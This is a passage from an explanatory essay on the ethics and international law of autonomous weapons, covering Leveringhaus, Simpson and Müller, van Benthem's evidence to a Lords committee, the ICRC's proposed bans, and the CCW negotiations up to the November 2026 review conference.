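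They therefore required the risk to civilians to be both lower than with human soldiers and as low as is technologically feasible. Saving B's own soldiers does not justify a greater risk to A's civilians. They thought some weapons would meet both conditions, such as ones that recognise artillery and armoured vehicles by their heat and shape. They concluded that governments should regulate these weapons rather than ban them.

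What one compares the robots with matters a great deal. An army could also send soldiers forward with the robots to check targets at close range, which might be safer for civilians than using either alone, though more dangerous for the soldiers. If the second condition covers tactics as well as technology, an army that keeps all its soldiers at home may fail it.

The number of attacks matters too. Suppose robots halve the risk to civilians in each raid, but the army raids three times as often because it no longer loses soldiers. The civilians then face one and a half times their original risk. Simpson and Müller take seriously the worry that such weapons make war too likely. They say their conditions are necessary for the just use of robots but do not settle whether using them is permissible overall.

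They also consider the objection that being killed by a robot is especially horrible or disrespectful. They expect this feeling to fade as robots become common, much as people got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. This is their weakest reply. People can get used to things that are wrong, so we still need to know whether there is anything especially wrong with being killed by a robot.

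### Leveringhaus on dignity and the freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus has given that question more attention. He had left ELAC for other posts at Oxford by the time he published *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). In the book, he agrees with Sparrow that autonomous weapons are not unprecedented if we place them on a continuum with precision-guided ones, but he still finds them philosophically interesting. In the article *What's so bad about killer robots* (2016), he describes them as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made.

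The third chapter of Leveringhaus's book is about responsibility, and he returned to Sparrow's argument more briefly in a later survey of the ethical debate, *Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (2022). There he argues that the idea of a responsibility gap excuses those who deploy the weapon far too easily. They may not know what it will do, but they know that it may do something unforeseen, and they choose to impose that risk on other people. This is close to Simpson and Müller's point about negligence.

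He also questions whether a killing is permissible only if someone can answer for it. On one view, permissibility depends instead on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. That may be right about enemy soldiers who are still fighting, but it doesn't help with Sparrow's case, in which the victims have surrendered.

Leveringhaus is sceptical that autonomous weapons violate human dignity in some special way. A programmer who sends a robot to kill civilians treats them as mere means, but so does a pilot who bombs them to frighten their government into surrender. The harder case is a robot that picks one enemy soldier out of three, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Leveringhaus replies that a mortar crew firing at enemy positions doesn't choose which soldier dies either, because that depends on where the soldiers happen to be.

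The mortar crew arguably at least understands what it is to lose a life, but Leveringhaus doubts that this was foremost in the minds of NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw their targets. If killing without that awareness violates dignity, much of modern warfare already does.

Leveringhaus's own objection is that autonomous weapons remove the freedom not to fire. Soldiers have often held their fire out of pity or mercy, even under orders to shoot. An autonomous weapon that has selected a target will attack it, and nobody can revise the decision to kill at that point. Phelps, a Royal Air Force legal adviser, notes in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, a review of Leveringhaus's book, that Leveringhaus makes this argument on the assumption that engineers have fixed all the technical faults. The objection would therefore apply even to a robot that never mistook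 a civilian for a soldier.

Leveringhaus defends the objection that an autonomous weapon cannot spare an enemy soldier. The objection may seem odd because the soldier has no right to be spared, but Leveringhaus answers that rights are not the whole of morality, and that killing someone can be permissible without being desirable. He admits that a bomber crew has little chance to reconsider, but says that someone still has to decide whether to press the button.

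A more serious difficulty is that soldiers who are free to disobey an order to shoot are also free to commit atrocities, for example by disobeying an order to take prisoners. For this reason, advocates of autonomous weapons see the absence of human emotion as an advantage. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, though he thinks the gain would have to be large and that defenders of the weapons must prove it. His argument therefore raises the standard for using them but does not support an absolute ban.

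In practice he is more worried about recklessness. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. A robot might learn to treat children as threats after a child throws a rock at it. He thinks it is usually reckless to deploy an inherently unpredictable weapon outside very remote places.

Simpson and Müller's example of a malaria drug suggests a reply. Nobody can predict which patients will hallucinate, but we can know how many will, and the same could be true of a weapon's mistakes. Leveringhaus answered in 2022 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to perform better than people at that stage of their development. This claim about r₂ needs to be checked for each weapon and setting as the technology changes.

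### Crimes by individuals and breaches by states

Leveringhaus adds that the parties to a war are usually states, which can pay for the harm they do. When the American sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered Afghan civilians, the United States compensated those affected, even though he had acted outside the chain of command.

In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Hamilton suggested that the only sanction under humanitarian law was to charge somebody with a war crime. Van Benthem replied that war crimes concern individuals who commit certain serious breaches. An international court with jurisdiction may try these individuals, as may the state where the crime took place, the state of the suspect's nationality or, in some cases, a third state.

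State responsibility is separate from individual criminal responsibility. It arises automatically when a state breaches an obligation under international law, without proof that any individual committed a crime. The breach may still depend on someone's state of mind, as with the ban on attacking civilians, but other obligations have no mental element. In the illustration above, the state could be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions before some of the five strikes even if no individual was guilty of a war crime in any of them.

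This does not close the gap completely. If a strike went wrong although the army had done everything the law required, there may have been no breach, in which case the state is not legally responsible either. It could still choose to pay compensation. Payment alone would not satisfy Sparrow, who is concerned with holding individuals responsible, but a state that investigates a strike, explains it and pays the victim's family gives them much of what he thinks they are owed.

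Some lawyers have looked for ways to hold the commander criminally responsible. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes how the legal scholar Neha Jain applies two existing doctrines. Under *innocent agency*, someone who uses another person as an unwitting tool to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. This would cover a commander who sent a robot to massacre a village, but not one whose robot did so unexpectedly. Under *command responsibility*, a commander can be guilty if he fails to prevent or punish crimes by his subordinates. But this normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a robot cannot commit one.

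Establishing that a state broke the law is one thing and making it answer is another. Van Benthem described several ways to put pressure on a state:

- **Courts.** Another state can bring a case if a court has jurisdiction. Britain has accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but China and Russia have not.
- **Countermeasures.** A state may respond to a breach with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Her example was European sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, where those sanctions breach obligations owed to Russia.
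- **Reporting and review.** Treaties can require states to submit information about how they comply. Publicity can also damage a state's reputation.

She spoke of these as means to get compliance. General Deverell, who gave evidence beside her, preferred to call them means to *seek* it, since sanctions and court cases may fail. When Lord Hamilton mentioned a drone pilot who had killed people at an Afghan wedding and never faced charges, van Benthem declined to judge that case. But she said that violations are still violations when they go unpunished, which often happens because no court can hear the case or nobody has an interest in bringing it.

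The lack of courts also makes it harder to know what humanitarian law requires. Van Benthem pointed out that we have a good sense of what human rights law requires because courts and other bodies keep applying it. Humanitarian law is applied this way much less often. If nobody litigates the first wrongful strikes by autonomous weapons, the law on these weapons may stay vague for a long time.

### A responsible person and a recorder

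In *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca propose that militaries and manufacturers "design for responsibility", so that it is always clear who in the chain of command is responsible for the force a robot uses. They want armies to assign responsibility for deploying and supervising each weapon to a particular person or group, and designers to make it possible to find out who programmed the robot and why it acted as it did.

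Naming a responsible person in advance would prevent the programmer, the operator and the general from blaming one another. It does not by itself answer Sparrow's objection about fairness. A captain ordered to launch a weapon he has never seen tested would, if named, be a scapegoat. The person named should at least have the test results and the authority to refuse the mission. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) likewise argues that commanders must remain accountable for decisions to use force and must not treat AI as a substitute for conscience.

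Leveringhaus and Giacca also suggest fitting robots with "black boxes", like those in aircraft, to help prosecute violations of the law of war. In the illustration, recordings might show that three of the five wrongful strikes took place in towns where the weapon was not approved to operate. Investigators could then start with the commanders who sent it there, then look at the engineers.

A weapon's recorder may log that the software classified an ambulance as an armoured vehicle with 94% confidence, but not why. A weapon that dives into its target will probably destroy its recorder, so it would have to transmit the data before impact, and an enemy may be able to jam the transmission. The launch unit could at least keep a copy of the orders, the search area and the software version. Somebody outside that unit should hold the copy, because the people it might incriminate have the most reason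 to get rid of it.

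## Human control, new law and the negotiations in Geneva

A recorder only helps investigators after a strike has gone wrong. Leveringhaus and Giacca also recommend that operators be able to override a robot at any stage of its deployment, so that somebody can stop the strike. Van Benthem doubts that a general demand for human control helps lawyers much.

### What counts as control

The override condition is demanding because an operator can only override a weapon he can still contact. This excludes the radar-seeking weapon that its commander could not call back. Yet armies want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, as the ICRC (2021) notes. The condition is also weak in one respect, because the strike goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, and a weapon that fires within a second of finding its target leaves him no time to do so.

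Leveringhaus and Giacca offer this as advice to manufacturers and armed forces and do not claim that the law requires it. They also note that a promise of control can be vague. BAE Systems, which built the experimental Taranis aircraft, had said there would always be a need for a human in the loop, but Leveringhaus and Giacca point out that the company still had to explain at what stage the human came in.

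Van Benthem told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that people can agree that human control is needed but fundamentally disagree about what it means. In 2022 seventy states jointly called for "appropriate" control, judgement and involvement, but acknowledged that they understood "appropriate" differently. "Meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, is no clearer. She listed several things it could mean, ranging from careful programming and user training to direct human input before every use of force.

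Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a valley for tanks for one hour. He has control if control means setting the weapon's parameters and training the crew, or if it means confining the weapon to a certain place and time. He may not have it if control requires him to be able to explain throughout why the drone picks its targets, because image-recognition software can be opaque. He doesn't have it if control requires him to approve each strike.

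Van Benthem thought that the strictest of these readings required more than humanitarian law does, and that the law might contain no overarching requirement of human control. She was unsure whether states would gradually read "meaningful human control" into the existing rules or decide that the phrase is unworkable and drop it.

How much control people should have over a weapon also depends on the purpose of that control. General Deverell told the committee that human control guards against the machine's mistakes, so a weapon that never made any could in principle do without it. Leveringhaus's argument about the freedom not to fire is a reason for control even over such a weapon. Better technology therefore weakens only the first reason for control.

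### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC had been urging states to agree on limits since 2015, but it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 the ICRC came down in favour of binding rules and made three recommendations:

- Ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- Ban autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.
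- Restrict the rest, for example to targets that are military by nature, to a limited area, time and number of strikes, and to places without civilians, with a person supervising who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) keeps all three and gives the legal reasoning in more detail. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. That person therefore has to make legal judgements at activation that cover every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area, for as long as it is active. The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as an attack that begins at activation. On this view, the officer whose drone may hit nine tanks has nine attacks to assess before launch. He can do that only if the area is small, the time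 is short and the possible targets are few.

The ICRC's method here is very close to van Benthem's. It goes through distinction, proportionality and precautions in turn and works out what each requires of the user, without assuming a separate duty of human control. The ICRC is less careful in public. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November review conference, urges states to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase van Benthem finds unclear.

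The researchers and the ICRC agree that unpredictable weapons are dangerous. Leveringhaus and Giacca thought in 2014 that deploying an autonomous weapon would have highly unpredictable consequences and might therefore be too risky, and van Benthem wants users to know a weapon's margin of error. The ICRC goes further and suggests that weapons which rely on machine learning are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful. Leveringhaus and Giacca held that this is not true of autonomous weapons as a class.

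The main question is whether a known error rate counts as a prediction. An engineer may be unable to explain why a piece of software mistook a particular lorry for a tank, but know from testing that it makes this mistake once in 1,000 times. Simpson and Müller would accept that if the rate is low enough. The ICRC asks for only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects, which seems compatible with their view. But in discussing swarms, it doubts that a commander who has only probabilities can anticipate the effects well enough. That seems too strict as a general rule, since gunners have always worked with probabilities. The doubt is more convincing for weapons that keep learning after launch, because the weapon in use is then no longer the one that was tested.

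The ICRC differs most from the Oxford authors over the ban on targeting people. Its legal argument for the ban is that a person's status depends on context and can change within seconds. Even a white flag is ambiguous, according to the ICRC, because Canada and the United States are among the states that read it as an offer to negotiate, while Belgium and France read it as surrender. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, since it could be expected to strike many soldiers who had already surrendered.

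Leveringhaus and Giacca shared these doubts about recognition but allowed for exceptions. Van Benthem did not propose such a ban to the Lords, and Simpson and Müller preferred regulation. The ICRC's ethical argument is closer to the Oxford work. The ICRC says that taking people out of the decision removes the possibility that somebody will choose not to use force even when it would be lawful. This is close to Leveringhaus's argument about the freedom not to fire, though he did not think that freedom justified an absolute ban.

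The third recommendation is close to the conclusion of *Robo-Wars*, which saw a lawful role for autonomous weapons mainly against other machines and in remote places. Leveringhaus and Giacca are stricter only on the override, which they want at every stage. The ICRC asks for supervision and intervention as far as feasible, and accepts a reliable self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where they are not feasible. The ICRC is stricter on civilians, because it would keep these weapons away from them altogether. That would be a new rule, since the rule of proportionality tolerates some harm to civilians.

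*Robo-Wars* and the ICRC also compare different things. The paper is about whether machines can outperform people. The ICRC thinks this is the wrong question, because people are responsible for the attack either way. It compares using a weapon against a target the user has chosen with using one against targets the user hasn't chosen. This is a better comparison, but the ICRC also says that autonomous weapons always make the law harder to follow. It supports this by reasoning about how the weapons work and gives no figures on civilian harm. Its reasoning would not persuade someone who thinks a frightened gunner makes more mistakes than a good sensor.

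### A treaty or a clearer reading of the law

In 2014 the three main proposals for governments were to rely on existing law, to ban autonomous weapons, and to suspend work on them while states decided what to do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for national moratoria the year before. In *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca weigh all three proposals. They conclude that neither blanket endorsement nor blanket condemnation is likely to be possible "at the present stage of technological development", and propose to regulate robotic weapons case by case.

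In practice, states would review each weapon periodically and analyse its risks. These would include technological risks, such as an enemy hacking the weapon and turning it on civilians, and political risks, such as that an army unable to fight robots may attack civilians instead. States and armed forces would also agree on standards of care governing where, and for what purposes, soldiers may use a given weapon.

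This avoids having to define autonomy, which would be as much a problem for a moratorium as for a ban. It also suits a technology that the authors expected to arrive in small steps. Its weakness is that each state would mostly judge its own weapons, usually in secret. Two states could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody would be able to settle the disagreement.

Van Benthem wants states to clarify existing law together. She told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that armies cannot train their forces properly until states say, for example, whether recklessness is enough to break the ban on attacking civilians. She welcomed a British proposal for a manual on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The Oslo Manual, which has a chapter on such weapons, and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations are models for this. However, she noted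 that it is unclear how far states will accept what outside experts write.

She worried that the states that matter most would not join a treaty. She doubted that it would influence them anyway, as treaties sometimes do, because governments are investing so heavily in the weapons. She also worried that by calling new rules necessary, states might imply that the present ones are insufficient, and so weaken them.

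Suppose a treaty restricts autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A state outside the treaty sends an autonomous weapon to attack lorries the enemy has borrowed from farmers. Its lawyers could argue that states would not have needed the treaty if existing law had already forbidden such an attack. The ICRC answers that new rules would add to existing law and not displace it. Writing that into the treaty would help, but it would not stop a government from making the argument.

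General Deverell raised a sharper objection with the committee. Some witnesses had said both that autonomous weapons cannot possibly comply with humanitarian law and that the law needs new rules for them, and he could not see how to reconcile the two claims. The ICRC's paper contains an answer, which is that states disagree about what the existing rules require of these weapons. A treaty can be worth having even if it only records one interpretation that they all accept.

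Earlier weapons treaties partly support the ICRC's position. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most then judged that this was still not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The number of victims fell greatly, but some military powers never gave the mines up. Bans on blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets worked better, and the ICRC thinks this is because nobody had yet fielded those weapons. It would like to ban autonomous weapons that target people before anyone fields them.

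There may not be much time left to agree on new rules. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from mines. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, which welcomed the ICRC's position, drew attention to a March 2021 report by UN experts on Libya of weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. By March 2026 the ICRC (2026) saw a trend towards looser limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they use them against.

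Article 36 therefore wanted the CCW to move directly to negotiations, or states to start their own outside it. A group of states did this when the CCW could not agree on cluster munitions, writing their own convention in what became known as the Oslo process. Van Benthem pointed out that states outside the CCW can vote by majority and set a deadline. She thought every disappointment in Geneva slightly increased the incentive to leave.

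When Lord Fairfax asked each witness for one recommendation to the government, she said that Britain should lead on the law and go deeper than repeating that the law needs clarification. Otherwise, she warned, clarification would become a tool for "discursive procrastination". Her own proposal carries this risk, because a state that wants no new limits can call for clarification for years without saying what it thinks "doubt" or "recklessness" means. In October 2025 the ICRC wrote that states still held different views about which limits follow from existing law.

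### Geneva and Westminster in 2023

On 16 May 2023, ELAC held a side event at the Palais des Nations in Geneva during a session of the Group of Governmental Experts. Van Benthem moderated a panel of delegates from Britain, Costa Rica, the Netherlands, Palestine and the Philippines. ELAC said the aim was to move beyond asserting that international law applies to autonomous weapons and examine precisely how it applies. The panel discussed how to make claims about what the law says, where states agree about particular obligations, and what might come next. The panel was well chosen, since Britain wanted to clarify existing law while Costa Rica and the Philippines were among the states calling for a treaty.

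That session of the expert group ended with a consensus document, though van Benthem recalled disappointment in the room. Five weeks later she appeared before the Lords committee in London. She had also sent the committee written evidence on how international law applies to autonomous weapons, which the Bishop of Coventry told her was very helpful.

Much of the session was about what Britain should do alone. Lord Hamilton worried that national limits would put the country at a disadvantage against less scrupulous enemies. Van Benthem thought people exaggerated this, because unpredictable weapons also endanger the soldiers around them, which gives armies their own reasons to want reliable ones. She advised the committee to consider human rights law as well, and whether states have a duty to keep autonomous weapons from armed groups.

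The committee also asked about definitions. The Ministry of Defence had a policy against having fully autonomous weapons but no working definition of them, which General Deverell called slightly odd. Van Benthem preferred a common understanding of their characteristics to a strict definition, because a distinction that makes sense now may not make much sense later.

The committee cited her work in its report that December, and recommended that the government adopt a definition and ensure human control throughout the life of a system. It thought getting an effective international instrument soon was more important than deciding whether it should be binding. In its response of February 2024, the government declined to adopt a definition and said that existing humanitarian law was a sound framework. Hers was the eleventh evidence session of the inquiry, so it is unclear how much of the report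 is due to her.

There is even less evidence of influence on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Giacca later became a legal adviser there, but nothing shows that he brought the proposals in *Robo-Wars* to the organization, and the two bans the ICRC proposes go well beyond them. ELAC lists no ICRC speaker at its side event.

### Where the talks stand

In late 2023 the members of the CCW asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had just called on states to conclude negotiations on a treaty by 2026. The group met twice in 2025 and twice in 2026. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said the group's draft was good enough to begin negotiations.

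By August 2026 the elements took up 22 paragraphs of the group's draft report. In a working paper for that month's session, the ICRC (2026) said that the elements captured much of the discussion, reflected areas of convergence and fulfilled the group's mandate. It also said that a binding treaty would need several more.

The draft then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already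 covers these weapons. Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to block the mandate.

The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

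Van Benthem's forecast has held up fairly well. In 2023 she told the Lords that she was not hopeful about a new binding protocol, but that "deadlock" was too strong a word and that states still found the CCW a useful place to talk. The new mandate goes somewhat further, because the group now has to draft something. But the United States or Russia can block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026. The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as happened with cluster munitions, but probably without either country.
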